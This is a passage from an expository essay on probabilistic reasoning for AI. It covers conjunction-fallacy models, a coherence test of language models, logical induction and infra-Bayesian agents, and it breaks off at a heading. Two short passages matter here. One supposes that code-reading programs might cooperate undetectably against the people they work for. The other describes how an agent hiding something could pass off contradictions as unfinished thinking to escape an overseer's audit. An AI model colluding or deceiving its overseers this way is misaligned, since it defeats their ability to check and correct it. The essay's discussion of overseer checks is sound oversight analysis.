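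But the simple noise model does not fit the original Linda results. It implies that at most half of people will commit the fallacy, and that the average estimate for a conjunction can't be higher than the average for either of its parts. In the rating task, 82% committed the fallacy, and the average ratings were 5.6 for the conjunction and 3.5 for "bank teller". Costello and Watts reply that confusing features of the task inflated the error rate. They also suggest that people may misread conjunctions more often than simple events. If the misreading rates were 10% for "bank teller" and 25% for the conjunction, the average estimates in the earlier example would be 14% and 27% respectively.

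The Bayesian sampler could explain such a difference if people draw fewer samples for complicated events. But this assumption weakens the model's most successful prediction, that the biases in the addition rule cancel. If estimates for conjunctions and disjunctions are both noisier than those for simple events, the biases cancel only when P(A) and P(B) add up to 1.

The quantum account requires an order effect. If "feminist, then bank teller" is more probable than "bank teller" alone, then more people must say yes to "bank teller" when it comes second, by at least the size of the fallacy. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested this in seven tasks, each with about 300 to 500 French students. The students answered two yes-or-no questions, in one order or the other, about Linda or another character known to produce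 the fallacy.

The simplest quantum models failed in all seven tasks, and more general ones failed in at least three. In two of those three, any order effect was smaller than ten percentage points, which Boyer-Kassem and colleagues treated as negligible. In the third, a Linda task, the answers violated the QQ equality because 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 35% did in the other.

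The Linda results are even worse for the quantum account than this suggests. In one Linda task, 8% of students said Linda was a bank teller when that question came first and 7% when it came second, so the account can hardly explain a fallacy of more than a few points. In the other, the figures were 1% and 4%. However, yes-or-no answers may not measure the same thing as ratings, and these students never judged a conjunction directly.

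Pothos and Busemeyer respond only to the failure of the simplest models. They also cite a 2018 study by Yearsley and Trueblood, which found order effects and conjunction fallacies together. The fallacies were of a size that quantum models allow. The quantum account may be right about some cases, but its main attraction was its generality, as Boyer-Kassem and colleagues point out.

### Language models

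The Linda problem appears so often in language models' training text that their answers to it reveal little. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on new problems. In one type, the model received a news source's track record and a new claim from that source. Potash asked in separate conversations how likely the claim was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful and if it was careless. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the source is careful, a 90% probability that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 50% if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, so a direct answer of 70% would be incoherent.

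Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. By asking some questions in three wordings, Potash also estimated how much of the incoherence persisted when the wording changed:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistence clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
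| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

The persistent figure weights large gaps more heavily, so it can exceed the average. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from sensitivity to wording. Averaging several answers would reduce that kind of error, but not Gemini's more persistent contradictions.

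On problems involving conjunctions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give the conjunctions higher probabilities than their other answers implied, as people do, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them lower ones. Potash notes that Zhu and Griffiths earlier found human-like violations of simple probability rules in language models, but these newer results don't show a bias that all models share.

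Every model was nearly perfect on artificial problems that supplied all the numbers. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged 16,900. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a supervisor could use incoherence as a warning sign without knowing the right answer. Coherence across separate conversations is a demanding requirement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes it from the weaker requirement of coherence within one conversation, where the prompt includes the model's earlier answers.

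### From human judgement to AI design

Some researchers think AI should copy the way people judge. In *Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition*, Khrennikov (2026) proposes quantum-like AI, which would use quantum probability on ordinary computers. The main aim is to build robots and avatars that are "behaviorally closer to humans". Khrennikov regards the apparent randomness of human judgement as structure rather than noise. Khrennikov adds that AI already uses various non-Bayesian methods, many of them developed ad hoc, while quantum inference comes from an established theory.

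*From Classical Rationality to Contextual Reasoning* (Bagarello, Gargano and Khrennikova, 2025) makes a similar case for finance. Asset prices depend on what investors expect, and investors often don't update their expectations as Bayesians would. AI that reasoned like investors, but faster, might therefore predict markets better and give investors more useful support. Bagarello and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether AI should correct such reasoning instead.

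A system that predicts investors needs a good model of them but need not share their mistakes. Farahmand (2023), in an article also called *Quantum Cognition*, recommends the approach as an architecture for human-like AI. Farahmand's example is Bob, who is suspected of an attack typical of a famous hacking group. People may find it more probable that Bob is both a skilled hacker and a member of the group than that he is a skilled hacker, and a quantum model can reproduce this judgement. But Farahmand also calls the judgement a fallacy that phishing attackers exploit by telling detailed stories, so a security system that made the same error would be easier to fool.

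The agent could also lose money. With the numbers from the quantum example, it would pay 37 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and sell for 7 cents a ticket worth $1 if she is a bank teller. These two trades leave it 30 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel, and if she is not a bank teller, there are no payouts. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the agent has to pay another $1. It therefore loses at least 30 cents in every case.

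Pothos and Busemeyer argue that quantum judgements can be rational, and can even avoid Dutch books, if the two questions really are incompatible. For example, "bank teller" might mean something different to a person who has just been thinking about feminism. But they accept that it is a mistake to treat questions as incompatible when someone can easily check both answers together, such as whether a Scandinavian has blond hair and blue eyes. Most questions an AI system has to answer about the world can be checked together in this way. So can the bets on Linda, since the same facts about her settle both.

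People's own reactions also suggest that the conjunction fallacy is an error. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of physicians their mistakes, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. By contrast, many people who made Ellsberg's choices stood by them after reflection. This doesn't prove that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but it makes them a better reason than the conjunction fallacy to reconsider the classical theory.

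The Bayesian sampler offers a better defence of incoherence, because any agent that relies on small samples will make errors, and accuracy may matter more to it than consistency. But a computer can store its samples and use the same ones for every question. In the coconut example, it could add one imaginary case to each of three exclusive outcomes: a miss, a hit that leaves the coconut in place, and a hit that knocks it off. After the one successful throw, these get probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the probability of a hit is 3/4, and the estimates are coherent while still being cautious.

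Another proposal would use quantum models to help people who rely on AI. *System Level Intervention for AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a paper about military decisions, reports that three popular generative AI applications failed to identify conjunction fallacies, and suggests adding a "quantum cognitive alignment layer". A quantum model might help predict when an officer will misread advice, but an ordinary check of the conjunction rule would be enough to find fallacies in the advice itself.

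### Learning what people want

A system that learns people's preferences from their answers has a stronger reason to model their errors. Suppose a traveller will pay $14.80 for insurance that pays $100 if a storm cancels a flight, but only $11.60 for insurance that pays $100 if the flight is cancelled for any reason. In fact, storms cancel 6% of these flights, and other causes cancel 4%. An AI assistant that assumes the traveller knows this and maximises expected utility will infer that:

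- $100 after a storm is worth $14.80 / 0.06 = $247 to the traveller.
- $100 after any other cancellation is worth ($11.60 − $14.80) / 0.04 = −$80.

The assistant would conclude that the traveller would hate to receive $100 after a strike, and it might buy the narrower policy. A more plausible explanation is that mentioning a storm makes a cancellation easier to imagine.

A classical error model can handle this. Suppose the assistant knows that the traveller values every dollar equally and misreads 2% of remembered cases when thinking about cancellations in general, but 10% when thinking about storms. The prices imply estimates of 11.6% and 14.8%, and by reversing the noise formula the assistant recovers the true figures of 10% and 6%. It can then conclude that the traveller should prefer the broader policy at the same price. It could not learn the error rates from these two prices alone,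 and would need the traveller's answers to questions whose true answers it already knew. A quantum model could also be made to fit the prices, but would need similar evidence to separate what the traveller believes from what they want.

Order effects can mislead a system in a similar way. In the Linda task where answers violated the QQ equality, 33% of students said Linda was a feminist when that question came first, and 56% did when it came second. If users' answers to two questions about how an assistant should behave followed the same pattern, a company that always asked the questions in one order could report a majority that would disappear in the other order. Randomising the order would reveal the problem, and a classical model with separate probabilities for each order could describe it. A standard quantum model could not fit these answers, because it requires the QQ equality.

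Neither kind of model shows which answer the company should act on. An error model assumes that there is a correct answer behind what people say. That assumption is reasonable for flight cancellations but may be false for a preference that people form while answering. If it is false, neither 33% nor 56% is a mistake, and the designers have to decide what people should have considered before their answers count.

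## The digits of pi: probabilities for unproved mathematics

Before an agent has calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi, 1/10 seems a reasonable credence that it is a 7, but classical probability allows only 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to explain why. If A implies B, then P(A) can't be higher than P(B), because B is true whenever A is. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument applies to "not a 7", so its credence in a 7 must be 0.

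Classical probability requires an agent to be certain of every digit of pi, because a finite calculation settles each one. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit, but nobody knows a practical way to compute digit number 10^1,000,000.

Unlimited computing time would not be enough to meet the requirement in general. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. "Coherent" means that everything provable from the standard axioms gets probability 1, and that probabilities add for sentences that provably exclude each other. With such a program, someone could go through all the sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a list, always choosing one that keeps the probability of the whole list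 above zero. At least one of the two always does. The resulting list would be consistent and answer every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

An agent that is certain of every tautology in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and of nothing else, has to be able to recognise tautologies. Even in this logic, no method can do so quickly for all formulas unless P = NP. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). It is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other,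 but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

### Learning by thinking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that an agent should have to respect an implication only after discovering it. Until the agent calculates the digit, this permits a credence of 1/10 that it is a 7, but it also permits 9/10. Leonard Savage, also in 1967, thought that an agent with no better information should base its credence on how often similar claims are true.

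Conditioning can't represent what an agent learns from a proof. If an agent proves a theorem A and conditions on it, its new credence in B is P(A and B) / P(A). But a coherent agent already had P(A) = 1, so this equals P(B), and the proof changes nothing. Real reasoners do learn from proofs and calculations. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein calculated that general relativity predicts the drift, physicists treated this as strong evidence for the theory, although they had learned nothing new about Mercury.

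A Bayesian could instead put a prior over all combinations of true and false for the unproved sentences, and condition on each theorem once it is proved. For 300 sentences there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to store. A prior that treated the sentences as independent would be manageable, but then proving one would not change the probabilities of the others.

### A market in sentences

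Garrabrant and colleagues solved part of this problem with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the agent's credence in the sentence that day. A deductive process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

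The traders are programs. On day n, each one places an order to buy or sell shares, and the order can depend on all the prices up to that day. The program has to compute the order in time polynomial in n, so it can run a little longer each day, but not long enough to find proofs whose length grows exponentially with n.

Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's success by valuing its holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments, but its gains grow without limit under some of them. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list, and from then on gains 50 cents a day forever.

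A trader can also profit without knowing which of two statements is true. If "A or B" is on the list, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, buying one of each costs 50 cents and pays at least $1. Vanessa Kosoy has used a related market to learn from hypotheses that predict only part of the data.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. An agent whose prices meet it is a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, which would protect the agent even from a bookie who knows theorems the agent has not yet discovered.

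Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion:

- It goes through a list of all the polynomial-time traders, adding one more each day.
- It shrinks each trader's orders to limit its possible losses, and combines all the orders into those of one large trader, in which later traders count for less.
- It sets prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

In the last step, the orders depend on the prices and the prices on the orders. To handle this circularity, Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change continuously as prices change. A rule can then adjust the prices by raising the price of every share the large trader would buy and lowering the price of every share it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys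 only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whatever turns out to be true.

The algorithm searches by brute force for prices close enough to these that the large trader gains at most $1/2ⁿ on day n, and so no more than $1 in total. Because the large trader could exploit the market if any single trader could, this limit means that no trader can exploit it.

### Betting on distant digits

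A much smaller market shows how prices can settle near 1/10. Each day, three traders bet on whether some distant digit of pi is a 7, and they learn the answer before the next day's betting. They start with $1 each and expect a 7 in 5%, 10% and 45% of cases. Every day, each trader divides all its money between "7" and "not 7" in the proportions it expects, and the winning bets share the pot. A ticket that pays $1 on a 7 therefore costs, in dollars, the fraction of the total money bet on "7". On the first day, the price is ($0.05 + $0.10 + $0.45) / $3, or 20 cents.

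If the first digit is not a 7, the third trader's money falls to $0.55 / 0.8 = $0.69, the other two gain, and the next price is 16 cents. If a tenth of all the digits are 7s, the market develops like this:

| Digits revealed | 5% trader | 10% trader | 45% trader | Price of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 20.0¢ |
| 10 | $1.31 | $1.61 | $0.09 | 8.8¢ |
| 100 | $0.34 | $2.66 | $0.00 | 9.4¢ |
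| 1,000 | $0.00 | $3.00 | $0.00 | 10.0¢ |

The traders' shares of the money change exactly as a Bayesian's credences in three hypotheses would. A logical inductor includes every polynomial-time trader rather than just three. If one of them had a fast way to predict the digits, it would make money and the prices would follow its predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no pattern the traders could use beats the overall frequency, the prices approach that frequency. They assume, but do not prove, that pi's distant digits are unpredictable in this sense. The digits also have to be very far out, since a trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, so the example in *Logical Induction* uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential.

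### What the prices get right

The prices of a logical inductor converge to a classical probability distribution, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 5 cents on each. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1.

Prices can be right long before there is a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove that it always will, and each run takes far longer than the last. The only way to prove the claim for a particular input is to finish that run. After enough runs, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is already close to $1 on day n. The prices of the three separate outputs also add up to about $1, even if nothing yet indicates which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare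 this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Logical inductors are also calibrated. If one assigns probabilities near 80% to infinitely many claims, about 80% of them are true, provided that the proportion of true claims converges. It may not converge if the claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single distant digit of pi determines whether the claims in each group are all true or all false. A probability of 50% is then sensible for each claim, but the agent will look badly calibrated for long stretches.

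Finally, a logical inductor learns what its own credences are. The price of a sentence such as "today's price of X is between 60 and 70 cents" approaches $1 if the sentence is clearly true and $0 if it is clearly false. The inductor can also price a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents, because the share would pay $1, and sell if it were clearly above. The price therefore ends up so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side it is on. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later credences. Roughly, conditional on its later credence in a claim being above 95%, its current credence in the claim is at least about 95%.

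### No guarantee for today

All of these results concern the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a deadline by which its price will be close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is a theorem by checking the sentence's price after its deadline, and no program can decide that for every sentence.

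The criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any one day either. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. Even without that change, the algorithm gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences each day. Every other sentence has a price of zero, and so does its negation.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it has no way to direct its computation toward the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but resembles practical methods that combine many forecasts. They leave open whether a simplified market would work well in a limited field.

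### How large a departure this is

A logical inductor gives each sentence a single price, so its credences are precise, and in the limit its prices obey Kolmogorov's axioms. On any given day, though, the prices violate them. The theorem of Mercier and colleagues shows that this is unavoidable for any program that gives probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. Logical induction therefore doesn't require an agent's current beliefs to satisfy the axioms, only that its beliefs approach satisfying them over time. This is a much smaller departure from classical probability than quantum probability is, and it is better justified, because satisfying the axioms now is impossible rather than just inconvenient.

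Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities useless to finite beings if a program can only approach them in the limit, because at any finite stage no one knows how close the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. This objection applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. The results about early learning partly answer it because they concern prices on actual days, but they too hold only after some unknown day. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a weaker standard under which, for example, an agent that has learned A, and that A implies B, must be certain of B.

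The violations can be expensive when someone else has more computing power. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on "7" at 10 cents for each of 1,000 distant digits, and a bookie has calculated them all and found that 100 are 7s. The bookie makes $90 by buying the tickets on those 100 digits and another $90 by selling the agent tickets on the other 900. The criterion protects the agent only from polynomial-time traders, so its best defence against a better-informed bookie is not to bet.

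### Forecasting a proof that P ≠ NP

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, and two leading experts disagreed about how soon it would be solved. On 25 November, Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Eight days later, Fortnow repeated a long-held prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

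In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reacts to the news that AI models had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Fortnow thinks the remaining gap to P ≠ NP is enormous. A proof has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow sees no good approach to that. A commenter replied that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, even though that also required ruling out every possible arrangement.

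Both experts expect P ≠ NP to be true but disagree about when a proof will appear. Classical probability applies without difficulty to forecasts of events like this. But if P ≠ NP is provable, classical probability already requires a credence of 1 in the statement itself, so the proof that VP ≠ VNP could not have made a coherent agent more confident. Logical induction allows such a proof to raise an agent's confidence. However, it doesn't assign P ≠ NP a particular probability today, so it can't show how confident anyone should be.

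It does suggest looking at how similar beliefs have turned out. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps with the best possible method, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω = 2. In November 2026, OpenAI's models completed a proof that ω = 9/4. One surprise is weak evidence about P versus NP, but a calibrated reasoner would take it into account.

Forecasts of proofs can also go wrong. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture with a lot of evidence but no proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest asking whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

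The answer to P versus NP would affect logical uncertainty. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). An agent would then rarely need to guess at such theorems, unless the algorithm were too slow to use.

### From credences to choices

Good credences about mathematics don't guarantee good decisions. A program that compares its options has to consider what would happen if it chose each one. But its choice follows from its own code, so all but one of these suppositions are logically impossible. As the program works out what it will do, its credence in the impossible ones approaches zero, and its credences conditional on them may not be sensible.

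Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), avoid this problem by judging advice on its results. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises.

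Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7. A hypothesis might recommend the ticket and predict a reward of 30 cents. In tests the ticket will pay about 10 cents on average, so the agent learns to take the 15 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents value such tickets at their average reward, as long as the digits are unpredictable to efficient programs. When several of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into many different patterns, including cooperation. Unlike logical induction, this theory deals with choices directly, but both theories' guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent may also lose a lot of reward during the tests, and some mistakes are too serious to make even once.

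### Predicting programs and checking beliefs

AI agents may often need to predict other programs, including copies of themselves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its time limit or it doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could become gradually more confident of cooperation while the search continues. But better predictions could also make it easier for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate against the people they work for, in ways that people can't detect.

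Logical uncertainty also makes an agent's beliefs harder to audit. An overseer who examines a logical inductor on any given day will find contradictions, even if nothing is wrong with it. Potash tested language models and found that larger contradictions went with larger errors, so contradictions are still worth looking for. But an agent that was hiding something could explain a contradiction by saying that it had not finished thinking, and the overseer might have no quick way to check.

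Unfinished thinking is a poor explanation if an agent's credences in a claim and its negation still add up to 1.2 after months of further computation, but it is much more plausible if the agent has failed to notice a distant consequence of its own source code. An overseer could therefore test simple relations between beliefs repeatedly, and compare the agent's earlier credences with the answers to questions that have since been settled. The overseer can't learn from the theorems about logical inductors how quickly these gaps should close in a real system, and would have to judge that from experience with similar systems.

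## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

An agent with limited computing power can't work out everything about the world around it, just as it can't work out every digit of pi. Theories of Bayesian learning usually avoid this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the agent starts by giving the true environment any probability above zero, its predictions will come to match what happens, but this isn't guaranteed in general when the true environment is missing from its hypotheses.

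A real agent's hypotheses almost never include the true world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. The agent is also part of that world. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Vanessa Kosoy explained that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so the agent itself is too complex to be one of them. The agent could also falsify an otherwise perfect prediction of its own choice by reading the prediction and doing the opposite.

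Other agents cause a similar problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. To do well against everything in H, Alice may need a strategy more complicated than anything in H. But if she uses one, Bob's assumption about her is false. The grain of truth problem, which is still open, is to find a general and natural class that contains the strategies needed to learn it. One partial solution uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents reason about each other without an infinite regress. Kosoy considers this solution fragile because the agents must agree in advance on the type of oracle and prior.

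An agent with the wrong hypotheses can lose forever without noticing. Suppose an opponent repeatedly picks heads or tails, and the agent wins $1.10 for guessing correctly and loses $1 otherwise. All of the agent's hypotheses treat the picks as tosses of a coin with some fixed bias, so it guesses whichever side has come up more often. The opponent has a copy of the agent's code and always picks the other side. After 1,000 rounds, each side has come up 500 times and the agent has lost $1,000. The agent is now almost certain that the coin is close to fair, so it expects to make five cents on the next guess.

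Adding the hypothesis "my guess is always wrong" would solve this problem. But an opponent with more computing power than the agent could switch to a pattern the agent has not considered.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for cases where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. They introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under their online names, Vanessa and Diffractor. An infra-Bayesian agent looks for simple properties that the world has, rather than a complete description of it, and uses them as well as it can.

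### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, and the agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, so Kosoy says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a credal set. For this sequence, the set would contain every distribution under which every second bit is certain to be 0, with no restriction on the other bits.

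Appel and Kosoy give the more practical example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. People are harder to predict, partly because they may react to what the robot did earlier, so a hypothesis can give a set of distributions for their behaviour.

The agent has an ordinary prior over these hypotheses. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Kᵢ, then

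value of a plan = the sum over i of wᵢ × (the plan's lowest expected reward in Kᵢ)

The agent therefore assigns weights to hypotheses but not to the possibilities within each one. In the guessing game, suppose it gives weight 0.9 to "the coin is fair" and 0.1 to "anything could happen". A plain guess is worth five cents under the first hypothesis and −$1 under the second, so its value is 0.9 × $0.05 − 0.1 × $1 = −$0.055, and the agent declines to play. If the agent can choose its guess by tossing its own coin, which the opponent can't predict, it wins half the time whatever the opponent does. Guessing this way is worth five cents under both hypotheses, so the agent plays. Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume the agent has such a coin, because its random number generator might be biased or readable from outside.

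The true world must still satisfy at least one hypothesis, but this is a much weaker requirement than realizability. The hypothesis "anything could happen" is always true, but an agent that believes only this has no reason to expect anything good from its choices.

Mathematically, this is still the maxmin rule applied to a single credal set, so it is not yet a new decision theory. That set contains every average, weighted by the prior, that the agent can form by picking one distribution from each hypothesis's set.

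### Remembering what the news ruled out

A maxmin agent that updates every distribution separately may abandon its own plan, as happened with Ellsberg's urn. Appel and Kosoy fix this by storing more than probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple version of the idea. Each member of the set is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. It values a payoff f as

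λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions. The agent values a payoff at its lowest value under any measure in the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every measure has scale 1 and offset 0.

When the agent learns something, it updates in three steps:

- It restricts each distribution to the outcomes that are still possible. The scale shrinks to match, instead of the probabilities going back up to a total of 1.
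- It adds to the offset the expected reward from the outcomes that the news has excluded.
- It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

Take the earlier bet on the urn, where the agent wins if the ball is yellow and otherwise plans to back black over red. Let x, which is between 0 and 2/3, be the chance of black, and count a win as 1. After the agent hears "not yellow", each distribution keeps a chance of 1/3 for red and x for black, and its offset becomes 2/3 − x, the chance of winning with a yellow ball. A bet on black is then worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 under every distribution. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which is lowest when x is 2/3. The two extreme distributions are enough to show the result:

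| Chance of black, x | Scale | Offset | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These are the same values as before the news, so the agent bets on black as planned. An urn with few black balls is bad for this bet, but it has many yellow balls, which the offset accounts for. The third step has no effect here, because the set already gives payoffs of 0 and 1 the right values.

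If yellow had paid nothing, every offset would be 0. The lowest value would then be 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent would bet on red, as it would have planned. The two cases have the same chances and the same news, and differ only in the prize for a ball that was not drawn.

The right choice can even depend on what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In one, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the coin has landed heads. The lowest values, before rescaling, are:

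| What the agent would have said after tails | Saying "heads" now | Saying "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that ignored the other branch would give both answers a lowest value of 0 and have no reason to prefer either. An agent that uses offsets should give the same answer it would have given after tails.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy says the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning. Aryal and colleagues show that when there are finitely many outcomes, a program can store these beliefs by keeping only the extreme points of each set, and updating never creates new extreme points.

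However, to update by this rule, the agent has to calculate how well it would have done in situations that did not occur, which may take a lot of planning. Its beliefs also become harder to interpret, because they mix evidence about the world with rewards the agent might have had. After observing "not yellow", the agent could still report that black has a probability between 0 and 2/3, but an overseer could not tell from this range why the agent bet on black.

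### Worlds that predict the agent

Offsets also matter when something in the environment predicts the agent. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 million only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950. An agent that conditions on heads in the ordinary way counts only the $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the $500,000 it could expect from tails, so it pays.

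The agent also needs a way to represent a predictor too complex for it to model. Kosoy lets the predictor make any prediction and supposes that the agent gets an infinite reward if the prediction is false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always contains $1,000. The agent's worst case is $1 million if it takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if it takes both. The infinite reward does not conflict with anything the agent observes, because a reliable predictor never makes a false prediction.

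This fails if both boxes are transparent and the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the million. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large one empty, so the agent never sees the million and the prediction is never tested. The basic theory therefore can't handle worlds where an agent is punished for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. Kosoy told Filan that adding some random noise to the agent's actions would solve this, but called the fix "a little hacky".

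### What the agent can learn

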